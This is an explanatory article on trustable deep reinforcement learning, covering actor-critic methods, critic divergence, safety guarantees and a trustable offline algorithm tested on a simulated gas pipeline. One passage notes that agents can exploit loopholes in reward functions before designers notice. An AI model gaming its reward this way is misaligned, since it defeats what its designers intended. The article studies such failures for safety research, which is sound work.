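# Trustable deep reinforcement learning: what it takes to rely on a learned agent

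## How actor-critic agents learn

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and reward. The network controls an agent, which might be a game player, a legged robot or a program that schedules repairs. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The method has produced champion players of Go and video games, and is now part of how large language models are trained. However, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) observed in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* that engineers use it far less than classical methods to control robots, mainly because a deep agent is very sensitive to its starting conditions and can change its behaviour drastically during training.

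Trustable deep reinforcement learning is the study of what evidence would justify letting a learned agent act where mistakes have serious consequences, and how to build agents that provide that evidence. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki (2020) proposed the name in *Trustable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Data Utilization*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles. Her agent is an actor-critic, as are many in the field. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, so errors in those estimates carry over into the agent's behaviour.

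### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action) and a reward function. For example, the states of a machine might be good, worn and failed, and the agent's actions might be to repair it or wait. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Real equipment often breaks this assumption. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) taught a small four-legged robot to walk. Because of hardware delays, the current sensor readings were not enough, so they added the previous five observations and actions to the state.

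An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps later counts for about 3.5. Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. The agent's objective is the expected return J, the average return over all possible episodes.

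Actor-critic learning relies on three further quantities. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage A(s,a) is the difference Q(s,a) − V(s). Suppose the agent repairs a worn machine half the time and waits otherwise, and the expected return is 12 if it repairs and 8 if it waits. Then V(worn) is 10, the advantage of repairing is +2 and the advantage of waiting is −2. The advantages in any state always average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities.

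### The policy gradient

The actor is a network with adjustable parameters θ, and training moves θ in the direction that increases J. A short derivation shows how to find this direction without knowing how the environment responds, even though J depends on that response.

Write J as a sum over every possible episode τ, each with its probability P(τ) and return G(τ):

J = Σ P(τ) G(τ)

Only P depends on θ. The slope of any positive function equals the function times the slope of its logarithm, so

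∇J = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) G(τ)

which is an average over episodes, and the agent can estimate an average by running episodes. The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not contain θ. An action also cannot affect rewards that came before it, so only the later rewards need to count towards it, and on average these amount to Q. The result is the policy gradient:

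∇J = average of Σ ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s,a)

with the sum running over the steps of the episode. (Strictly, each step carries a further discount factor, which many implementations leave out.) In words: make each action more likely in proportion to the return that follows it.

The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, replaces Q with the return the agent collected. This estimate is right on average but very noisy, because a return depends on many chance events. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki notes that this noise makes REINFORCE learn slowly.

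### What the critic adds

The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return. A baseline b(s) that depends only on the state doesn't change the average gradient. In each state, it subtracts the sum over actions of π(a|s) · ∇log π(a|s) · b(s), which equals b(s) times the gradient of the summed action probabilities. Those probabilities always sum to 1, so their sum has zero gradient.

The worn machine example shows how subtracting a baseline reduces variance. Suppose the policy has one parameter θ, and the probability of repair is 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the probability is 0.5, and ∇log π is +0.5 for repairing and −0.5 for waiting. Without a baseline, an episode with a repair contributes 0.5 × 12 = 6 to the gradient, and an episode with a wait contributes −0.5 × 8 = −4. The average is 1, but each sample is five units away from it, and nearly half of any small batch may push θ the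 wrong way. With V(worn) = 10 subtracted, the repair contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the wait contributes −0.5 × −2 = 1, so the average is unchanged and the variance is zero. In real problems some variance remains, because returns vary even after the same action, but the state value is close to the best baseline available.

Nobody hands the agent V, so the critic has to learn it. After each step the critic compares its old estimate with a slightly better informed one, made from the reward just received and its own estimate for the next state s′. The gap is the temporal-difference error:

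δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The critic moves V(s) slightly towards the new estimate. The actor uses the same δ to estimate the advantage, because δ would equal the advantage on average if V were exact.

Here is one full update. The critic holds V(worn) = 10 and V(good) = 14, and γ is 0.9. The agent repairs, pays 1 for the work (r = −1) and finds the machine in good order. Then

δ = −1 + 0.9 × 14 − 10 = 1.6

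With a step size of 0.5, the actor's parameter θ moves from 0 to 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability of repair rises from 0.50 to about 0.60. With a step size of 0.1, the critic's V(worn) moves from 10 to 10.16. If the agent had instead waited, earned 1 and ended with a failed machine that the critic values at 7, δ would have been 1 + 0.9 × 7 − 10 = −2.7. Both δ and the slope for waiting are negative, so θ would still have risen, to 0.675, and the probability of repair to about 0.66.

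The true advantage of repairing was 2, not 1.6. The estimate was too low because the critic undervalues a machine in good order, whose true value is about 14.4. Relying on the critic lowers variance but introduces bias. Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, describe the usual compromise, which is to add up several real rewards before using the critic's estimate. Cevher's course notes, *Deep and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), give conditions under which the bias disappears, but these require a critic of a special form, fitted as well as that form allows.

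### Learning from another policy's data

The update above is on-policy, meaning that it uses data from the policy being trained. Once θ changes, the old data no longer come from the current policy, so the agent must collect more. Off-policy methods learn about one policy from data that another produced. Most of them keep a replay memory, a store of past steps (state, action, reward, next state) from which training draws random batches. Random draws make it less likely that a batch contains consecutive steps, which are very similar. Training can also reuse each step in many updates, so the agent needs less new data, which matters on a physical robot. Haarnoja and colleagues trained their robot off-policy in about 400 episodes, or two hours of walking, and point out that too many falls would have damaged it.

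In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed data set, such as maintenance logs or patient records, and never acts until training ends. The policy already in use, which produced the data, is called the behaviour policy, and the learned policy proposed to replace it is called the new policy. The dissertation uses this setting, which suits tasks where it would be too dangerous to let an untrained agent act. But offline learning also removes a safeguard, because the agent can't try an action that its critic overrates and be corrected by the result, as an agent that keeps acting eventually would.

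Data from the behaviour policy show its habits, not those of the new policy. The importance ratio corrects for this:

ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_behaviour(a|s)

If the behaviour policy repairs a worn machine 20% of the time and the new policy would do so 60% of the time, each recorded repair counts three times, and each recorded wait (40% against 80%) counts half. Correcting a whole episode means multiplying the ratios of all its steps. An episode with ten recorded repairs can get a weight of 3¹⁰, about 59,000, from those steps alone, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. Wang and colleagues use one ratio per step instead of the product, cap it at a fixed ceiling, and add a second term to correct for what the cap removes. That term relies on the critic, so it brings the critic's errors back into the estimate.

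### Two common algorithms

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is on-policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to allow several training passes over each fresh batch of data, which often led to destructively large changes with the plain policy gradient. PPO tracks the ratio between each action's current probability and its probability when the batch was collected, and gives no further credit once that ratio has moved more than about 20% in the favourable direction. If repairing has a positive advantage and its probability started at 0.50, the objective stops rewarding increases at 0.60. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the average was 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. The average without clipping was negative because of one task, in which the unclipped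 version ended up far worse than random. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not prevent one. It also does not make changes safe, because a policy can reach a dangerous action in small steps.

Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trained the walking robot, is off-policy. It adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, which keeps the agent trying alternatives. Its critic estimates Q from the replay memory. For each stored step, the algorithm takes the recorded reward and next state, draws a fresh action for that state from the current actor, and uses the critic's value for that action to complete the target. Because this action comes from the current policy rather than the old one, the update needs no importance ratio. However, the critic must be reliable for actions that may never have occurred in the data.

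### Why the critic can fail

Some methods provably converge when the critic is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Table-based Q-learning, which estimates the values of the best possible policy, converges to the right answer provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Haarnoja and colleagues prove a similar result for an idealised form of their method, and say that they can run that form exactly only with a table. Real problems have far too many states for a table. A neural network has to generalise across states, so an update for one state changes the values of others.

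A two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) shows how badly this can turn out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through a version with a discount of 0.99. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so the true values are zero. The critic has a single weight w and estimates the values as w and 2w, so w = 0 gives the right answer. If w starts at 1 and only state 1 is updated, the target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and the estimate is 1, so w goes up. But raising w also raises the estimate for state 2, which raises the next target. At a step size of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update and passes 11,000 after a hundred updates.

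An agent that followed these transitions would spend nearly all its time in state 2, where each update pulls w down slightly. About two dozen of these updates cancel one update at state 1. On-policy data include enough of them, but off-policy data may not. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, use the name "deadly triad" for the combination of function approximation (values that share parameters), bootstrapping (targets built from the critic's own estimates) and off-policy data. *Learning to Play* (2026) points to a case in which on-policy training also diverged, so the claim in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) that any two of the three are safe together is too strong for neural networks.

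*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) measured how often this happens in practice. The researchers trained variants of deep Q-learning, which has all three ingredients, on 57 Atari games under 336 settings. They limited the rewards so that no true value could exceed 100, but in 61% of the basic algorithm's runs, an estimate did. No estimates grew without bound, and many passed a million and then came back down, but runs with impossible values tended to play worse. More bootstrapping made impossible values more common, as the theory suggests. They appeared in 94% of basic runs when the target used one real reward, and in 21% when it used ten. Larger networks, which the researchers had expected to behave more like tables, made the basic algorithm less stable.

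One common remedy is a target network, an older copy of the critic that is used to compute the critic's targets. Training either refreshes this copy occasionally or lets it trail slowly behind the critic, so an update cannot immediately raise its own target. This helped considerably in the Atari runs. In the two-state example it only slows the growth of w, which is still multiplied by 1.98 at each refresh if the critic fits state 1 perfectly between refreshes. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves convergence for a modified target network with a penalty on large weights, but only for linear critics, not deep ones.

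Twin critics address a related fault, the overestimation of action values. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic misjudges each by +1 or −1 at random. The higher of the two estimates is then 10.5 on average, so a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick overestimates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that actors trained against a critic also have this problem. They train two critics and use the lower estimate to compute the target, as does soft actor-critic. The result may be too low, but they consider this less harmful because the actor avoids actions that look bad and so does not spread the error. But the two critics learn from the same stored experience and the same targets, so they can both be wrong in the same direction, and then the lower estimate is wrong too.

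Larger ensembles of critics help further. Tasdighi and colleagues report that they largely eliminate the instability in practice, though this is based on benchmark results rather than a proof. Even a stable critic may estimate its agent's performance poorly. Some of the Atari agents played reasonably well while their critics predicted returns of around 1,000, ten times the possible maximum. These critics still ranked actions roughly correctly, even though their predicted returns were meaningless.

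## What it means for an agent to be trustable

Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki wrote her definition for offline learning, where an organisation considers replacing its behaviour policy with a new one. She calls the new policy trustable if it meets two conditions:

1. "it does not demonstrate undesirable behavior to achieve a better policy"
2. the new policy is "at least as 'good' as the behavioral policy with high confidence"

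Undesirable behaviour covers two kinds of action: those that an expert has marked as dangerous in a given state, and those that the behaviour policy never tried there, so that nobody knows whether they are safe. "Good" refers to expected return. In symbols, the conditions are

π_new(a|s) = 0 whenever action a is hazardous or untried in state s

Pr( J(π_new) ≥ J(π_behaviour) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted chance of error, for example 5%.

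She grants that a perfect reward function would make the first condition unnecessary, because dangerous actions would lose reward. But designers develop reward functions by trial and error and may discover a loophole only after an agent has used it, so it is safer to forbid known hazards outright.

### Robustness, safety and generalisation

A better-known division, from the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), splits trustworthiness into three properties. A robust agent performs well despite disturbances to its observations, its actions or the environment. A safe agent stays within a limit on constraint cost, a signal separate from reward that counts unsafe events. An agent that generalises performs well in environments that differ from those it trained in. A self-driving car needs all three because it has to cope with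 a dirty camera, avoid collisions and drive in cities it wasn't trained in.

The dissertation covers only safety. It avoids most other aspects of trustability by assuming that the environment does not change and that the agent can observe the full state. A new policy could meet both of the dissertation's conditions and still fail as soon as a sensor drifts.

Xu and colleagues leave out the comparison with an existing policy. Their formula for robustness selects the policy with the best worst case, but that worst case may still be worse than what the organisation already has. They also define each property by the agent's true expected return or cost, which nobody knows. Their closing outlook lists how to certify these properties from evidence as an open problem, along with explainability, privacy, ethics and human trust.

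*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey of agents built on large language models, divides the subject differently again, pairing safety and robustness with privacy and system security. Such agents hold passwords and read private documents, so a leak is among the worst things they can do, whereas a pipeline maintenance agent has few secrets to leak.

### Trust and trustworthiness

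The lists differ because the agents have different jobs. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) allows for this by defining trustworthiness relative to a contract, meaning an explicit commitment about the model's behaviour. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract only if it is capable of keeping it. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) calls all the contracts that apply to one system its "trustworthiness profile". The dissertation's definition amounts to a profile with two contracts.

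Trust is the attitude of a person who believes a model can fulfil a contract and accepts the risk of harm if it does not. Someone watching a simulated pipeline burst has nothing at stake, so their belief in the model is not trust in this sense. People can trust an untrustworthy model, which leads to misuse, or distrust a trustworthy one, which leads to disuse.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring how much a person trusts the model, making the model worse, and measuring again. An operator who trusts a maintenance agent because of its polished dashboard will still trust it after it is made worse, so the trust was unwarranted even if the agent was excellent to begin with. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise distinguishes warranted trust from appropriate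 trust, which can match the agent's abilities by luck.

"Trustable" in the dissertation's sense falls somewhere between the two. It describes the policy rather than anyone's attitude, but the words "with high confidence" make it depend on evidence as well. The same policy might fail the test with 50 recorded episodes and pass it with 5,000. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the policy is equally trustworthy in both cases, and the extra episodes provide a good reason to trust it.

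That reason is only as good as the evaluation. Jacovi and colleagues say that an evaluation is trustworthy if only a model capable of keeping the contract can pass it. When a policy is judged on old records, those records must resemble the conditions in which it will work, so the dissertation has to assume that the environment doesn't change.

### A sound algorithm and a sound policy

The dissertation defines trustability twice, first for a set of algorithms and later for a policy. The difference affects what "95% confidence" means. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, place the guarantee on the algorithm:

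Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero unacceptable. The probability is over the data sets the algorithm might have received. Suppose 100 hospitals each run the algorithm on their own records with δ = 0.05. On average, at most five will get an unacceptable policy, but the guarantee doesn't show which ones.

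Algorithms of this kind may also return no policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the usual design, in which the algorithm picks a candidate using one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The formula treats this result as a success, so a low δ means little unless the reader also knows how often it happens. For example, if 95 hospitals get no solution and the other five all get harmful policies, the guarantee still holds, even though every policy the algorithm released was harmful.

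A similar gap exists for agents that learn while they act. Theorists often bound the number of bad episodes, or the total return lost to mistakes. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that such bounds don't show when the mistakes will happen. If an agent is allowed 200 bad episodes in 10,000, the next episode could be one of them. The paper's algorithms therefore produce a certificate before each episode, which gives a range for the current policy's expected return and a limit on how far that return falls short of the best possible. If each episode is one patient, a doctor can step in when the certificate is too weak, although it bounds only the expected return and not what will happen to that patient. The algorithms also require a finite set of states and actions, so they don't carry over directly to deep networks.

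### What a guarantee covers

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety, in which safety constraints are encouraged, satisfied with a stated probability, or guaranteed at all times. A learned agent's safety is also uncertain because its behavior depends on the data it learned from and on chance in its training run, so it helps to ask whether a guarantee holds across different data and training runs.

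The weakest common kind covers the average episode. If c is 1 at each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, the requirement is

E[c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …] ≤ d

With a budget d of 1, an agent may take one unsafe step in every episode. It may also take 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of 100 and none in the others. Both average 1, but the first agent never completes a safe episode and the second does so 99% of the time. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow the designer to limit the probability instead:

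Pr(every step of the episode is safe) ≥ 1 − δ

A small enough budget for the average number of unsafe steps per episode also limits the chance of having any, because that chance is never more than the average. A budget of 0.01, for example, ensures that at least 99% of episodes are safe. But a high chance of a safe episode does not guarantee a low average, as the agent with rare but long lapses shows. The 99% is also an average over starting states, so an agent that always fails from a state that starts 1% of episodes can meet the same budget. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) criticizes average budgets partly because they provide no probability of safety from a given starting state.

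It also matters whether a probability applies to each step or to a whole episode. Brunke and colleagues write their version for each step. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a 360-step episode is safe only about 70% of the time.

Guarantees over data have the form that Thomas and colleagues use. The dissertation's second condition is one of these, with the behaviour policy as the benchmark. Another common benchmark is the best possible policy, whose expected return is J*:

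Pr( J* − J(π) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys "probably approximately correct" (PAC) results. These guarantee that the learned policy is within ε of the best, except with probability at most δ. They do not guarantee that the best policy is safe, since "best" means highest expected return.

A guarantee over states leaves no room for chance. For a safe region C it requires that

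if s₀ is in C, then s_t is in C at every later step t

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends such hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, as in a car crash, and softer limits where the agent can recover. Hard limits need an accurate model of the environment and tend to make the agent cautious. The dissertation's first condition also applies to every state, but it only rules out actions that the expert listed or that are missing from the records. It doesn't restrict the consequences of actions, so a policy still meets the condition if a permitted action leads to disaster.

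To cover disturbances, the designer specifies a set U of everything that might go wrong, such as sensor errors up to a certain size, and requires acceptable performance under all of it:

J(π, u) ≥ J_min for every u in U

Control engineers have long worked this way, though Brunke and colleagues note that the classical methods are largely limited to linear systems. The guarantee does not hold for disturbances outside U.

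Finally, a guarantee may cover training. If ω is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of one run, the ideal would be

J(π_ω) ≥ J_min for every seed ω

Proofs for deep agents don't go this far. Mestres and colleagues come closer than most. They bound constraint violations for every policy an agent passes through during K updates, and the bound holds for all of them with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the failure probability allowed for each update. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, δ can be at most 0.00005, but under their formula this takes at most about 2.6 times as many episodes per update as 95% confidence in a single update. They used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that the practical version breaks some of the assumptions behind the proof.

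### Three hard cases

In some tasks, though not in maintenance, an agent can be safe by doing nothing. A parked car never hits anyone, so a safety constraint alone can't distinguish it from a good driver. The dissertation's second condition excludes an idle agent if the behaviour policy earns more than idling would. But it allows an exact copy of the behaviour policy, since the copy is equally good, and the copy is trustable as long as the behaviour policy avoids the listed hazards. An algorithm that always returned the behaviour policy would therefore have a perfect safety record but be useless. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues also measured how often their algorithm changed the treatment in simulated diabetes experiments. The algorithm could change it safely with three to six months of data.

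An agent can have an excellent average return and still fail catastrophically in one episode per thousand. Suppose the old policy earns 100 in every episode, while the new one earns 110 in 999 of every 1,000 episodes and loses 2,000 in the other. The new policy averages 107.9, so it passes the second condition. It fails the first only if someone has listed the action that causes the loss as hazardous, or if nobody has tried that action.

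Penalising variance, a traditional remedy, doesn't solve the problem. The new policy's return has a standard deviation of about 67, but so does the return of a policy that earns 41 or 175 with equal chance, which has the same average and never has a catastrophe. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki also criticises variance for this, but her second condition relies on the mean, and the catastrophe is no easier to detect from that. A separate limit on catastrophes, such as one per 10,000 episodes, works because no amount of reward can then make up for them.

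Checking that an agent stays within that limit takes many episodes. If a catastrophe occurs in one episode in a thousand, a test of 500 episodes will contain none about 61% of the time. It takes roughly 3,000 episodes without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, and ten times as many for one in 10,000. Xu and colleagues warn that standard benchmarks rarely trigger critical events and so underestimate risk.

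The last case is an agent that outperforms a dangerous behaviour policy but is still dangerous. If the old policy ends in a serious failure in 10% of episodes and the new one in 8%, the new one may well meet the second condition. It also meets the first if the failures come from ordinary actions taken at the wrong time. Most people would hesitate to call such an agent trustable, but it fits the definition because neither condition limits how much harm the agent can do.

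### Is it enough to beat the old policy?

A relative standard is attractive mainly because an organisation can check it with records it already has. The average return in those records estimates the old policy's return, and statistical methods can estimate the new policy's return from the same records. Nobody has to know the best possible policy or agree on an acceptable score. Steier argues that a policy learned from hospital records should not be used without quantified confidence that it improves on the status quo. Wei (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, describes an actor-critic method that provably improves on a reference policy while satisfying safety constraints, even when the records cover only part of what could happen.

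The standard also has some experimental support. Thomas and colleagues required that a new insulin policy not make dangerously low blood sugar more common than it was under the initial policy. In 200 simulated trials, their algorithm never returned a policy that violated this requirement. A conventional algorithm often returned one that did, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

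The objection to a relative standard is that it inherits the old policy's faults. If the old policy is bad, the standard is low. The old policy also determines the data, and the first condition bars the new policy from using an action in a state where the old one never tried it. If engineers have always repaired a type of valve too late, the new policy can't learn to repair it early. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki regards the influence of past experts as a safety benefit, which is reasonable if the experts were careful. Elsewhere, though, she criticises methods that learn from a teacher's demonstrations because the quality of the demonstrations limits the agent, and much the same criticism applies to her own method.

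Refusing a new policy that fails in 8% of episodes is a mistake if the only alternative is an old one that fails in 10%. But often an operator could also shut the system down or put a person in charge.

Improvement can also be repeated, because the new policy produces new records from which the next one can learn. Mestres and colleagues prove a similar result for their method. If training starts from an unsafe policy, the excess violation shrinks by a fixed fraction at each update, down to a small remainder. If that fraction is 1%, about 5% of the excess is left after 300 updates. However, their agent keeps collecting fresh episodes with policies that are still unsafe, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on patients. Repetition also accumulates error. If each of ten independent rounds has a 5% chance of accepting a worse policy, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 40%.

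The most convincing reply is to add an absolute limit, since the statistical method doesn't require an old policy as the benchmark. In a separate experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 university students and required, with about 95% confidence, that the average prediction errors for men and women differ by no more than 0.05 grade points. That limit wasn't based on an earlier system's performance. An operator could similarly require that serious failures stay below 1% of episodes, whatever the old policy's record, which would rule out the agent that fails in 8%. Someone would have to choose the limit and defend it. Records from a dangerous policy may also contain too little safe behaviour to show that any new policy meets the limit, and in that case no new policy should be approved.

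## The Trustable Deep RL algorithm and its gas pipeline test

Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki built the Trustable Deep RL algorithm to produce policies that meet her two conditions. It trains an actor-critic agent on old records and removes forbidden actions from the resulting policy. It then uses a separate set of records to estimate whether the policy is good enough to replace the old one. She tested it on a simulated gas pipeline, where the agent decides each month how to deal with corrosion.

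She makes six assumptions about any system that might use the algorithm:

1. A behaviour policy is already in use, and someone has recorded its decisions and their outcomes.
2. Nobody may try the new policy on the real system before approving it.
3. The agent can observe the full state.
4. The agent chooses from a finite list of actions, although the states may be continuous.
5. Every episode ends after a finite number of steps.
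6. The environment does not change over time.

The second assumption accounts for much of the algorithm's complexity, since an operator who could try the new policy for a while would have less need to judge it from records. She describes the third and sixth assumptions as restrictive. She suggests retraining on recent records if conditions drift, but acknowledges that it is hard to know when to do so.

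### Training on old records

The algorithm reserves 30% of the recorded episodes for evaluation and trains on the other 70%. A policy can look good on its training records because it has fitted chance patterns in them, so a fair evaluation needs records that were not used in training.

The actor first learns to imitate the behaviour policy. For each recorded state, it predicts the probability that the behaviour policy chose each action, so it also learns how much the policy varied. The algorithm keeps a copy of this imitator, which supplies the denominator of every importance ratio when nobody can write the behaviour policy down, as with a maintenance crew's habits. The copy's mistakes matter most for rare actions. If the crew chose an action 2% of the time and the copy estimates 1%, every ratio for that action is twice what it should be.

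Next, the algorithm trains the critic by itself as a "dueling double Q-network", a refinement of deep Q-learning. "Dueling" means that the network estimates the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately, then combines them:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − average of A over all actions

The outlook for a badly corroded pipe is poor whatever the crew does next. With this design, every record from such a state helps the network learn that, regardless of the action recorded. "Double" means that one copy of the network picks the best next action and an older copy estimates its value, which reduces overestimation, as twin critics do.

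Finally, the actor and critic train together, starting from the weights they have already learned. The critic's targets come from Retrace, a method that Wang and colleagues also used. For a recorded step from s to s′, after which the behaviour policy chose a′, the target is

Q_ret(s,a) = r + γV(s′) + γρ̄ [Q_ret(s′,a′) − Q(s′,a′)]

where ρ̄ is the importance ratio for a′, capped at a fixed ceiling. The first two terms are the usual one-step target. The bracket is the amount by which the rest of the episode turned out better than the critic expected.

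Suppose r is −8, V(s′) is 100, γ is 0.99 and the rest of the episode returned 30 more than expected. If the new policy is half as likely as the behaviour policy to choose a′, the target is −8 + 99 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 30, or about 106. If the new policy would never choose a′, what happened afterwards is irrelevant, and the target is −8 + 99, or 91. Retrace therefore uses real rewards for as long as the new policy might have taken the recorded actions, and relies on the critic after that.

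The actor's update uses the same capped ratios, with Wang and colleagues' correction for what the cap removes. Their agent also collects new experience as it trains, and they limit how far each update can move the policy from a running average of recent policies. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki takes neither precaution. Her agent learns only from records, and to keep training stable she relies on the pretraining and on refreshing the critic's targets only once every 100 updates.

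### Removing forbidden actions

After training, two filters enforce her first condition by setting the probabilities of barred actions to zero. The first bars each dangerous action in the states that the expert has marked as its hazard zone. The second, the data-span rule, bars untried actions. The algorithm then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

This scaling can make an unlikely action much more likely. Suppose the actor assigns probabilities of 70% to doing nothing, 20% to cleaning, 9% to coating and 1% to replacing the pipe, and the filters bar the first two. Coating then gets 90% and replacement 10%, ten times its original probability, although nothing the actor learned in training made replacement a better choice. Training doesn't account for the filters, so there is no reason to expect the probabilities of the remaining actions to be in sensible proportion.

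The data-span rule is exact if the behaviour policy is known explicitly. Otherwise the algorithm has to infer from the records what the old policy might have done, and continuous states rarely repeat. For each action, it therefore keeps a list of every state in which someone took it. In a new state, it measures the distance to the nearest entry on each list and bars that list's action if the distance exceeds a threshold.

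García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, had used a similar threshold for agents that learn by acting, in tasks such as hovering a simulated helicopter. Their agent stores past states and the actions taken in them. In a new state, it repeats the action from the nearest stored state, with small random changes. If no stored state is close enough, a safe but mediocre controller takes over.

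In an informal experiment, García and Fernández found that an agent that always copied the controller's action from the nearest of 600,000 stored states kept crashing the helicopter. They attribute the crashes to small errors that add up and carry the agent into states unlike any of those stored.

Rules of this kind assume that similar states call for similar actions and that those actions have similar effects. These assumptions are least reliable close to a failure. If a pipe leaks once corrosion has eaten through 80% of its wall, 79% and 81% are very different conditions even though the distance between them is tiny.

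### Approval and hand-over

The algorithm approves the new policy if its estimated return and lower confidence bound on the reserved records are each at least as high as the behaviour policy's. Otherwise, the algorithm reports that it found no better policy.

This rule is weaker than her definition, which requires high confidence that the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Suppose the new policy has an estimated return of 100 with a lower bound of 80, and the old one has an estimated return of 99 with a lower bound of 70. The new policy passes, but its true return could easily be 85 and the old policy's 99. To be confident of an improvement, the new policy's lower bound would have to exceed an *upper* bound on the old policy's return. In the pipeline test, the calculated gap was wide enough to meet this stricter condition too.

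The stated confidence also applies only to a single attempt. If an engineer adjusts the settings and repeats the evaluation on the same records until a policy passes, each repeat adds another chance of passing by luck.

Once the policy is in use, the algorithm applies the same filters in every state. If they rule out every action, it reports an "unprecedented state" and hands the decision to a human. But if even one action remains, the agent takes it. For example, if crews have only ever done nothing in similar states, the agent will always do nothing too, however bad the pipe looks, unless the state falls within the expert's hazard zone. It would be safer to hand the decision to a human whenever the records cover too few actions to offer a real choice.

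When the algorithm hands over control, it can also recommend an action, meant to guide the collection of new data. The actor chooses this action with only the hazard zone applied. By the algorithm's own measure, the actor has no relevant experience of that state, so an operator who routinely follows the recommendations in effect switches off the data-span rule.

### The simulated pipeline

Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki had no data from a real pipeline, so she used a simulator. *Condition-Based Maintenance with Reinforcement Learning for Dry Gas Pipeline* (Mahmoodzadeh, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an article she wrote with three colleagues, describes it most fully. The simulator models a section of pipe 1.6 kilometres long with a wall 8.5 millimetres thick. Temperature, pressure and gas chemistry vary from day to day, and a single patch of corrosion grows deeper and longer. The pipe leaks when the corrosion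 is 80% of the way through the wall, and bursts when the operating pressure exceeds what the weakened wall can hold. Without maintenance, the pipe fails after about five years.

Each month the agent receives three numbers between 0 and 1: the depth of the corrosion as a fraction of the wall's thickness, its length as a fraction of what it would reach in 40 years without maintenance, and the increase in depth since the previous month. The agent then chooses one of five actions. An episode lasts up to 30 years but ends early if the pipe fails or the agent replaces it.

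| Event or action | Reward, in units of $10,000 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe survives the month | +5 | – |
| Do nothing | 0 | Corrosion continues |
| Pigging (sending a cleaning device through the pipe) | −3.5 | Corrosion stops for two weeks |
| Corrosion inhibitor | −13 | Corrosion slows by 95% at first, and by about half after a month |
| Internal coating | −80 | Corrosion stops for five years |
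| Replacement | −160 | Episode ends |
| Leak | −480 | Episode ends |
| Burst | −1,760 | Episode ends |

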